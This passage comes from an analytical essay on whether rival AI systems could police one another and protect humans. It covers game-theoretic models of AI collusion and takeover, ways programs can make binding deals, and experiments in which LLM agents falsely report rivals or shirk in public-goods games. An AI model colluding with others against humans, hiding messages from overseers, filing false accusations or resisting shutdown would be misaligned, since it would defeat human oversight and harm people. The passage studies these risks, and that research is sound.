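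AIs that own property and trade would also need a way to settle disputes. If they used the same law that protects people, they could not easily rob people without weakening the protection of their own property. People who had saved enough could then live comfortably after their labour had lost its value. Hanson recommends that people and AIs live among each other, so that many alliances based on shared interests include both, and that institutions treat the two alike as far as possible.

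### A coalition against any AI that seeks to dominate

Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a third approach in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which cooperative AIs, with help from people, band together to restrain any AI that tries to dominate the rest. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm had argued that human groups restrain their strongest members in this way. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whomever he likes, but people can gang up on a bully, and weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one.

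Hendrycks calls his coalition an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state with a monopoly on legitimate force. He describes AIs handing over power in return for protection and order. As with the pooled punishment fund, the arrangement remains peer enforcement only while the members can take that power back.

He also warns that the coalition would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against humans. Even so, he finds it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less dangerous than a single very powerful one.

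The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple argument for the same conclusion. If each AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's aims and one AI takes over, people have a one-in-ten chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them should be on humanity's side, and people could join a coalition with them. But a long war among the AIs could harm people who had no part in it. The argument is also weaker if AIs inherit their aims from similar training. The chance that none of 20 systems shares humanity's aims is 12% if their aims are independent, but 90% if either all of them share those aims or none do.

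### What the proposals assume

Although the three proposals differ, they share most of an argument, which has four premises:

1. AI systems will have conflicting aims.
2. No system will outgrow the others combined.
3. A system will gain more by reporting or resisting a defector than by joining it.
4. The rule that the systems enforce will cover humans.

Drexler relies most heavily on the reasons to report, and Hanson on the law's continuing to cover humans. Hendrycks needs all four.

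### Why conflicting aims may not keep AIs apart

AI systems seem likely to have conflicting aims, because rival companies train them for different purposes and Drexler would deliberately set critics against proposers. But rivals often collude. Cartel members cooperate even though they compete for the same customers, and Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland despite distrusting one another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, objected to Drexler's proposal. He thinks it is hubris to expect people to make 20 much smarter AIs betray one another if the AIs could all do better by cooperating. They could find a bargain that excluded humans, such as taking control and dividing the proceeds. In his view, only AIs with exactly opposed aims would have a reason to refuse.

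To see why, take two AIs that people will switch off unless they conspire. If they do conspire, they defeat the humans and toss a coin to decide which of them rules. Each values its own rule at 1 and being switched off at 0. How much it gains from conspiring depends on how it regards the other's rule:

| Value of the other AI's rule | Value of conspiring |
|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 0.5 |
| −0.5 (partly opposed) | 0.25 |
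| −1 (exactly opposed) | 0 |

Two AIs with quite different aims would therefore still conspire. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can control their systems' aims well enough to build two whose aims are exactly opposed.

Conflicting aims could still keep AIs from trusting one another to share the proceeds. The winner of a coin toss might rule without difficulty, but a promise to share power would be harder to keep. One AI would probably become stronger and have no reason to honour the promise, just as Powell's rising state had no reason to hand over territory. An AI that expected only a 5% chance of getting its share would value the conspiracy at 0.05, and people could easily offer it more. So it matters a great deal whether AIs can make binding promises.

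### How programs that read each other can make binding deals

Programs may be able to bind themselves in a way that states and merchants cannot, because other programs can read them. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two people who each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma once. Before choosing, each program can read the text of the other. Both people could submit this program:

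*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose a player gets 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, and 2 for defecting while the other cooperates. The agreement then holds for the following reasons.

1. If both players submit the program, the two texts match. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 1.
2. If one player submits a program that always defects, the texts differ. The other program defects too, so the cheat gets 0.
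3. Any other substitute also changes the text and triggers defection, so it cannot bring the cheat more than 0 either.

Neither player gains by switching, even though they never meet again and no court enforces the deal. In the deterrence condition, q is 1, and the punishment comes at the same time as the offence.

Tennenholtz extended the result to any game with any number of players. Each player submits a program that carries out an agreed plan if all the programs' texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs keep that player's payoff as low as they can. Players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could guarantee itself if all the others worked together to minimize its payoff. This is close to the folk theorem's result, but it doesn't require the game to be repeated.

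An agreement that depends on programs' texts matching exactly is brittle. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch notes that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, would make an otherwise identical program defect. Researchers have looked for sturdier designs, such as a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if their texts differ.

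*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that run one another instead. Such a program might cooperate 5% of the time and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the simulated move. If the opponent is the same kind of program, the simulated opponent may run a simulation of its own, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain with cooperation, so the chain lasts 20 levels on average, and both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this one defects 95% of the time.

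The same method becomes unmanageable with three players. Each simulation would have to account for two other players and would start 1.9 new simulations on average. After ten levels, more than 600 would be running at once, so a larger group needs a cleverer design.

Existing AI systems are also much harder to read than these programs. A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can reliably tell from them what it will do. Each AI would also have to know that the program it had read was the one running. Tennenholtz's players can rely on a computer that runs both programs, but rival companies would have to trust whoever ran theirs.

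Programs that can make a deal may still fail to agree on its terms. Two AIs might each submit a program that insists on a different division of the gains and punishes anyone who refuses it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier research focused on which agreements would be stable and paid little attention to such failures. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that the ability to simulate an opponent can enable new threats that leave both sides worse off. It also cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read one another's code sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived.

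If AIs could overcome these difficulties, they could make the promise that Powell's rising state could not. A program could show its rivals that it would keep sharing power after it became stronger, provided nobody could rewrite it later. This would help AIs hold one another to a rule that protects people, but it would help them just as much to keep a bargain that excludes people, who have no source code to show and so could not offer the same assurance.

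### When one system outgrows the rest

No agreement among the weaker systems can restrain an AI that is stronger than all of them together. An AI that grows even modestly faster than the others can become that strong fairly quickly.

Four AI systems begin with a capability of 1. The leader's capability doubles every 3.6 months, and that of each of its three rivals every 4.8 months. After t months the leader has 2^(t/3.6), and the rivals together have 3 × 2^(t/4.8). These are equal when

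2^(t/14.4) = 3,

which gives t = 14.4 × log₂ 3, or about 23 months. The leader then has a capability of 81 and each rival has 27. The rivals have improved enormously and lost their ability to restrain the leader anyway.

| Rivals that act together | Months until the leader matches them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 23 |
| 9 | 46 |

Tripling the coalition from three members to nine only doubles the time. The coalition loses more than eight months if one of the original three rivals stays out, or if all three join but waste a third of their strength through distrust.

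The example assumes that an AI's power grows in proportion to its capability, but what an AI can do in a conflict also depends on its computers, money, weapons and human allies. The leader would need about 46 months to match three rivals if power grew only with the square root of capability, and about 11 months if it grew with the square. Weapons might also help weaker AIs, as they helped people resist bullies, but Hendrycks thinks it may be difficult to find effective ways to destroy a robust AI.

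Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare times instead of strengths. In their model, the first AI to become powerful enough defeats the next if

attack time < rival's lag + rival's defence time.

If a rival is 60 days behind the attacker and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, it will be ready on day 63, so an attack that takes 6 days to prepare will easily succeed. If the rival is only 15 days behind and the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the rival is ready on day 18 and survives. Attackers will probably often have the advantage in cyberattacks, at least when neither side has invested much. For example, if a system has 100 flaws and its defender has fixed 10, an attacker that finds one at random has a 90% chance of getting in. A defender that fixes nearly all the flaws is much safer.

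### What is known about the pace of progress

The faster growth rate in the example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The rivals' doubling time of 4.8 months is only an illustration.

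*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were less certain. But a 10% error matters a lot when two growth rates are close. With the rivals' doubling time unchanged, the leader would match them after 16 months if its own doubling time were 10% shorter, and after 36 months if it were 10% longer.

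Whether a coalition can hold depends on how fast developers improve relative to one another, and the evidence on this is thinner. METR staff, who spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times the old pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

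Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up. If one company cut its doubling time from 7.2 months to 3.6 while three rivals that started level with it stayed at 7.2, it would match the three combined in about 11 months. But METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, and Google DeepMind assessed itself separately, so the two reports do not establish that a gap in pace this large exists.

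If AI helps to build better AI, the developer with the best systems may improve fastest, and its lead would grow more quickly than it would if rates of improvement were fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic.

Progress has been slower on work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A leader in programming may therefore have a smaller lead in strategy. These results also suggest that current models would audit one another poorly wherever an audit requires judgement about what to look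 for.

Rivals may not be able to see a dangerous lead coming. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rivals with so little information may respond too late or start a preventive war by mistake.

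### What an informer stands to gain

Even when no AI is dominant, each must decide what to do if it discovers that others are planning to take control. Suppose a successful conspiracy would be worth 100 to each member and a failed one nothing, and people offer 10 to any AI that reports it. An AI then does better by joining than by reporting only if the conspiracy has more than a 10% chance of success.

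If a single report is enough to stop the plan, and each of the other 19 AIs independently keeps quiet with probability x, the plan succeeds with probability x¹⁹. Joining is worthwhile only if x exceeds 0.89. With 200 AIs instead of 20, x would have to exceed 0.988. Even if success were worth 10,000 and the reward were still 10, x would have to be at least 0.7 with 20 AIs.

These figures support Drexler's preference for many different systems and for arrangements that a single defector can upset. But they depend heavily on the AIs choosing independently. If the other 19 AIs are copies that always make the same choice, the conspiracy succeeds with probability x. Joining is then worthwhile whenever x is above 0.1, and adding more copies doesn't change that threshold.

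Yudkowsky expects very intelligent AIs to behave more like the copies. They would be good at predicting one another's reasoning, so each could foresee that the others would cooperate if it did. AIs that reasoned alike might reach a bargain without exchanging a message, just as two suspects who know each other well might give the police the same alibi without having discussed it. People could not join such a bargain, because they could not predict the AIs well enough. Yudkowsky adds that if people could predict AIs that well, they could deal with a single AI and would not need many to watch one another.

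Drexler answers that this does not hold for every design. Systems with different abilities, information and roles might correctly conclude that collusion was too risky. He claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him. He thinks critics would need something close to a theorem to dismiss the whole approach. Yudkowsky accepts that no such proof is likely and that some possible set of 20 superintelligent AIs would include a traitor, but he doubts that developers could find such a set with current training methods. He also asks what people would do with weaker AIs that reliably fail to cooperate with one another, if somebody else will build stronger ones six months later. Drexler would use them for engineering, planning and mock attacks, to put strong defences in place before the stronger AIs arrive.

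Drexler is right that collusion is not inevitable, but people who rely on his approach need to know that the arrangement they have built is safe, not just that a safe one is possible. If the critics conspired successfully, the result would look exactly like honest agreement that the factory was safe. His case is strongest for systems that answer separate questions and that people can restart and test many times. It is weaker for agents that work for months on the internet, where they can meet the same partners repeatedly and communicate fairly freely.

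Hanson's and Hendrycks's proposals are more exposed to collusion. Their AIs must communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do in order to uphold a shared law or unite against a would-be ruler. Drexler lists these same conditions as favourable to collusion.

An AI that is rewarded for every report also has a reason to accuse the innocent, as did the guards who kept part of each fine. People would then have to judge between an accuser and an accused that both understood the evidence better than they did.

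### Whether the majority would enforce the law for humans

AIs might satisfy all the other premises and restrain one another effectively, yet leave humans out of the rule. The strong often bargain more easily with each other than with the weak, even when they are enemies. For example, two colonial powers might arrive in a small country where a clever local leader offers each of them help against the other. The colonisers meet constantly and understand each other's customs, while he sees them only occasionally. One coloniser mentions his offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, the other makes that coloniser a better offer, and the two divide the country. Similarly, AIs could exchange thousands of proposals while a person was reading one, and could perhaps hide messages in ordinary text.

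Critics can make this argument without assuming that AIs can read one another's code or reason identically. But weaker parties do not always lose, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence as members of larger coalitions. Humans could do the same only if some AIs wanted their help or cared what happened to them.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, asked whether the majority would keep enforcing the law on behalf of humans under Hanson's proposal. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the weaker party whenever a stronger one tries to dominate it. But a majority, weighted by power, could always decide to make an exception for humans and take their property.

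Grace found two reasons why a majority of AIs might not rob humans, neither of which depends on human kindness. Anyone who tries to organise such a majority risks punishment, because each potential recruit may report the plan. Those who join also set a precedent that others may later use against them. For example, suppose an AI would gain 1 by helping to rob humans and lose 20 if a later majority robbed it. It should refuse if the precedent raises the risk of being robbed by more than five percentage points.

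The strength of the precedent depends on how distinct humans seem as a group. If society contains many kinds of AIs and many combinations of human and machine, an attack on one small group might well lead to an attack on another. But if the division between humans and AIs is by far the clearest one, the AIs can join in attacking humans and expect the attacks to stop there. Grace therefore thinks it would be terrible to place humans and AIs under separate laws from the start. She would rather blur the division with a wide variety of minds and with trade and friendships between humans and AIs, which is close to Hanson's advice that people and AIs live intermingled.

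She also lists two supports for law that AIs might lack: most people would not rob a helpless minority even if they could do it safely, and many conform to what others do. It is hard to tell how much of the present safety of weak groups comes from law and how much from compassion. European colonists often enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there, so law can work among the powerful without including everyone. Hanson's example of retired people is also more favourable than the case of humans among AIs. Workers have a selfish reason to respect pensions because they expect to grow old, just as the fishers at Alanya expected to need one another's help, but an AI does not expect to become human.

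Humans might protect themselves by having something to trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, argues that humans and AIs with incompatible goals face a prisoner's dilemma by default. People want to switch off an AI that pursues the wrong goal, the AI wants to prevent this, and each side has a reason to strike first. Threatening the AI with punishment does not deter it further, because it already expects people to switch it off. It is in the same position as Stigler's thief, who will lose his hand however much he steals.

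Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. No court could enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the victims of a breach would no longer exist to sue. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a new medicine. The prospect of many more such exchanges would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

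If trade with humans is worth 5 a year to an AI and it values each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's, peace is worth 50, so it would not attack for a one-time gain of 30. If the value of trade falls to 2 a year, peace is worth only 20, and the AI does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain profitable for much longer than many people think. Hendrycks is more doubtful, because he sees little that humans could offer advanced AIs. He considers making AIs depend on human wellbeing, much as coral and the algae inside it depend on each other, but expects competition to favour AIs that escape the dependence. Once trade with humans was worth less to an AI than seizing their property, humans would be safe only if other AIs were willing to punish the theft.

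## Experiments in which AI agents report and punish each other

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems will hold one another to a rule, and whether they punish the right target. They test language-model agents, which use a language model to take actions over many steps toward a goal. Most experiments copy the public goods and commons games that economists ran with students. The experiment closest to the proposals for AI oversight instead makes agents compete and lets them report each other for breaking rules.

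### Reporting a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, built three simulated settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds.

- **Marketing.** Every round, each agent writes a social media post to promote a product. Each of 64 simulated users votes for a favourite post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
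- **Chatbots.** Two agents answer the same request, and the one that more of five simulated users prefer earns a reward of 1. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and forbid harmful or misleading answers.
- **Fishery.** Agents share a lake of up to 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 a round. The remaining fish reproduce, but the fishery closes for everybody if fewer than 100 are left. The rules require sustainable catches and honest reporting.

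Half the agents in each run were compliant and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt produced the non-compliant half by giving a language model extra training on bad advice and insecure computer code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The compliant agents had extra training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they skipped the extra training and told the non-compliant agents to win at all costs. Every agent knew the rules and could report others for free. In the simplest version, the platform removed any agent that another reported, and the removed agent earned nothing more.

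The badly trained agents broke more rules than the others in all three settings, although their training had nothing to do with advertising or fishing. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed many false reports against competitors. One wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Because of these reports, the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. In the deterrence condition, r was nearly as large as q, so obeying the rules gave an agent very little protection.

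In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. In marketing, rivals take votes whether or not they obey the rules. If 16 agents share 64 votes equally, removing any one of them raises the average from 4 votes to about 4.3. In the fishery, the lake can replace at most 225 fish a round, or about 19 for each of 12 agents. Removing an agent that catches 100 fish saves more than removing one that keeps to 19, so even a selfish agent does best to report whoever is overfishing.

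The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because removing an honest fisher still leaves a few more fish for the others. When Ye and Steinhardt told agents to win at all costs but did not mention reports, false accusations removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

The settings also differ in whom the rules protect. Overfishing harms the other fishers, who can report it, whereas deceptive advertising harms customers, who cannot report anyone, and costs a competing advertiser only votes. Reports were most accurate where the rules protected the enforcers themselves, as they did the fishers at Alanya. Three settings are too few to generalize from, but the pattern is a bad sign for humans who hope that AI systems will report one another on their behalf.

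### Making false reports less useful

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simple rule, which they call Naive, with four alternatives.

- **Checked.** A small language model, the verifier, examines the accused agent's recent actions. The platform removes the agent only if the verifier confirms a violation.
- **Backfire.** The verifier checks every report, and the platform removes the reporter if the verifier rejects it.
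- **RepVote.** Each agent has a reputation for accurate reporting. The platform adds up the reputations behind the reports against an agent, and calls the verifier only when the total reaches a threshold.
- **EscRepVote.** This works like RepVote, except that each false report lowers the reporter's reputation by more than an accurate one raises it, and the penalty grows with every repetition.

They scored each mechanism by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of rule-keepers it removed as the rounds passed. A score of 1 is no better than chance. A mechanism would score 3 if the share of violators it removed was always three times the share of rule-keepers it removed. The table gives the scores against badly trained agents, then the lowest and highest scores across all 12 combinations of setting and type of non-compliant agent.

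| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots. Compliant agents sometimes make honest mistakes, and the verifier sometimes rejects an accurate report, so Backfire removes agents that were trying to help. But it scored 6.83 among chatbots explicitly told to abuse the reporting system, because those agents filed so many false reports that the platform soon removed them. A designer who does not know what kind of agents to expect would do better with EscRepVote, which came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

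### How an agent loses its reputation

Suppose the verifier has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them. With Ye and Steinhardt's starting values, the agent's reputation is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + penalty).

Under RepVote, the penalty is simply f. Under EscRepVote, it is k × (1 + 2 + … + f), and with k = 3 the first false report adds 3, the second 6 and the third 9. An agent that has filed only false reports has these reputations:

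| False reports | Equal weighting (RepVote) | Escalating penalties (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Reports trigger the verifier once their combined weight reaches 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. After an agent has made two false reports, its next report weighs 0.40 under equal weighting, and it takes two reports from agents with that record to reach the threshold. Under escalating penalties, it takes four.

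Escalation also makes it harder for agents to protect their reputations by mixing false reports with true ones. When reports are weighted equally, an agent that files ten false reports can keep its reputation at 2/3 by filing 20 accurate ones. With escalating penalties, it would need 330.

The formula penalises honest mistakes in the same way. A reporter that is right 90% of the time would have a reputation of 0.73 after ten reports but 0.36 after 100, when its report alone could no longer get anyone checked. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but an agent that works for years would need a way to regain its reputation. The Maghribi trader Abūn also lacked one after he had cleared his name.

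In all four alternatives, the platform runs the verifier and carries out the removals. These alternatives therefore combine peer monitoring with third-party enforcement, as Drexler's proposal does. The agents never have to agree on who is guilty or act together against a violator.

The verifier was far weaker than the agents it judged, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to their 80 billion. It still helped, which is encouraging for people who hope to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But a false claim in an advertisement is much easier to recognise than a hidden flaw in the design of a vaccine factory. Ye and Steinhardt also did not test agents that try to deceive the verifier.

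### When punishment has a price

Agents lost nothing by reporting violations in these simulations, so they had no reason to leave it to others. But compliant chatbots overlooked obvious violations in early trials, and Ye and Steinhardt had to remind every agent to consider reporting its last opponent.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to pay to punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens for rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1. The experiment copied an earlier one with people, and the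 results below include both.

| Players | Average contribution | Contributed 5 or less | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |

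The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini's written reasoning included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Llama contributed as much as people did but rarely punished anyone, so the threat of punishment probably does not explain its cooperation.

The preference for rewards may have helped the group. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total. Without punishment, an average contribution of x leaves each agent with 40 + 0.6x tokens a round. At its high setting, o3-mini would therefore have earned about 47.5 without punishment, but it earned 37, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed. As in the large experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, punishment could leave a group worse off despite fairly high contributions. But the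 o3-mini figure comes from a single run.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that punishment did not increase cooperation. Six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played the game that Herrmann and his co-authors had used around the world. At every model size, final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. Teo contrasts this with a rise of about 12 tokens among people.

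Three of the six models directed more punishment at agents that had contributed more. Revenge does not seem to explain this, because agents that had been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round. Two of the three also showed the pattern in the first round, before any agent had been punished. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as a good enforcer should, but contributions did not rise with that model either.

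Punishment also had less to correct among the models than among people. Without it, contributions in Teo's human data fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions generally held steady or rose. The human benchmark is also favourable to punishment, since punishment did not raise contributions in Muscat or Athens. Teo's software recorded a zero for any punishment decision it could not read, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

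### A manager, a mediator and the effect of talk

Giving one agent the power to punish seemed to work better. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In some runs, one of them was a manager, who saw every contribution and could spend tokens to punish or reward the others. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager, but did so in between 56% and 76% of cases with one.

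The comparison overstates the manager's effect because agents in the managed groups could also talk to each other, unlike those in the baseline. When Seyedin and colleagues allowed talk but had no manager, Grok's rate rose from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's reached 62%. Talk may therefore account for most of the improvement, as it did in the experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues.

Cooperative peers could also influence a defector when they had no power to punish it. A group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept cooperation at 99.5% without a manager. But when an unmanaged group contained both Qwen and Grok, those two agents' contributions fell towards zero by the last round.

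An enforcer chosen by the group also needs somebody to watch it. Groups with an elected manager could replace it every five rounds, but groups whose members were all the same model never did so in 27 elections. The farmers of the *huertas* could dismiss a guard, a threat that was useful only because they might carry it out.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements for barter among 18 AI agents that were told to care only about their own gains. An agent could accept a trade, take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. The arrangements included public reputations, sanctions that agents paid for and formal complaints. Mediation, in which agents could hand a trade to neutral software that completed it for both sides, worked best. Even the most effective of six attacks reduced honest agents' gains by only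 13.3%. Mediation prevents cheating without the need for punishment, but it requires a neutral party that everyone trusts with the goods.

### Agents that write their own laws

Agents may be reluctant to create sanctions. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let groups of six agents propose and vote on rules, and gave other groups rules that a search program had developed in advance. Under the program's rules for a public goods game, agents were to contribute everything and pay to punish anyone who did not. In 30 runs, the groups that made their own rules never proposed paying to punish one another. They proposed a 5% penalty for low contributions but no way to enforce it.

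Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to make rules that punish their own members. Only ten of the 30 runs used the game in which agents could pay to punish, so the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In that game, the program's rules did better than the rules the agents had written, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.38 on a scale that combined productivity, survival and avoidance of harm and had a maximum of about 0.6.

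That advantage disappeared when contributing became wasteful. Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that each token put in the pot was worth only 0.75 when the players divided it. The program's rules still required full contributions and punished anyone who held back. The score was 0.48 under these rules and 0.54 under the agents' own. Effective enforcement made the group worse off because following the rule no longer benefited its members.

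In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed 7 fish a round. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them, and the software automatically carried out those that passed. Rehm tested eight models, with 40 runs for each combination of lake and government. A community survived if it completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if it had exiled some members.

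| Lake | Sustainable catch per round (35 needed) | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatally scarce | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Survival rose by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, which is nine more communities out of 40. The difference was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.035) but not after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (p = 0.21). Laws made no significant difference to survival when fish were scarce.

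A catch of 28 can feed only four agents, so without savings a community facing fatal scarcity has to lose a member. The agents understood this and drafted exile laws, but they voted most of them down. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposals would have exiled someone named in the preview, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

Rehm then showed voters different versions of an exile law from one run. They approved the law 8% of the time when it would immediately remove a named member, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Voters who saw the full program code still approved the delayed version far more often.

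An agent in this fishery can be exiled even if it has kept every rule, so exile is not necessarily a punishment. The fifth condition for peer enforcement requires reluctance to expel such an agent. The voters seemed to care about guilt, since approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when Rehm told them that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of whether they would exile a cheat.

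The delayed version may matter more for peer enforcement. Agents that refuse to sanction a particular colleague may still approve a general rule in advance, and software can then apply the rule without waiting for an agent to volunteer. This could overcome second-order free-riding, but a group might also approve harm that it would have rejected if it had known who would suffer.

### Why the results disagree

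Results differ on whether reasoning helps AI agents cooperate. In the public goods game of 2025, reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones. In Rehm's scarce fishery, extended reasoning raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 models in six games and found no clear difference in cooperation between reasoning models and others.

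The results may conflict partly because of the models tested. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared models from different companies, such as o1-mini and Llama, which differ in many ways besides reasoning. They ran their experiments in early 2025, so the results may not hold for newer systems. Rehm switched extended reasoning on and off in the same models, which better isolates the effect of reasoning.

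The game probably matters as well. A selfish player who reasons carefully will contribute nothing in a one-round public goods game, but in the scarce fishery will see that everyone will starve unless the group changes its rules. Reasoning could therefore reduce cooperation in one game and increase it in another without changing what an agent wants. Kumar and colleagues found that models came close to the best group outcome 64% of the time in a game where payoffs depended on the least effort anyone made, but only 0.5% of the time in a commons game.

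Adding sanctions to that commons game did not help. On a scale from 0 (the best group outcome) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), play scored about 0.05 higher with sanctions than without. This may be because players could sanction only members of their own group of five, although ten players drew on the same pool.

Small changes in the instructions can also reverse a result. Rehm found that under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own exile 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, so each model may have pursued a different one, while Ng and Shen told theirs to be selfish.

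Models may also recognise these games from their training. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, therefore designed a commons game in which agents are not told how their actions affect payoffs and must work it out from what happens to them and to others. Agents can also give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Models still differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation, so familiarity with a published payoff formula cannot explain all the variation.

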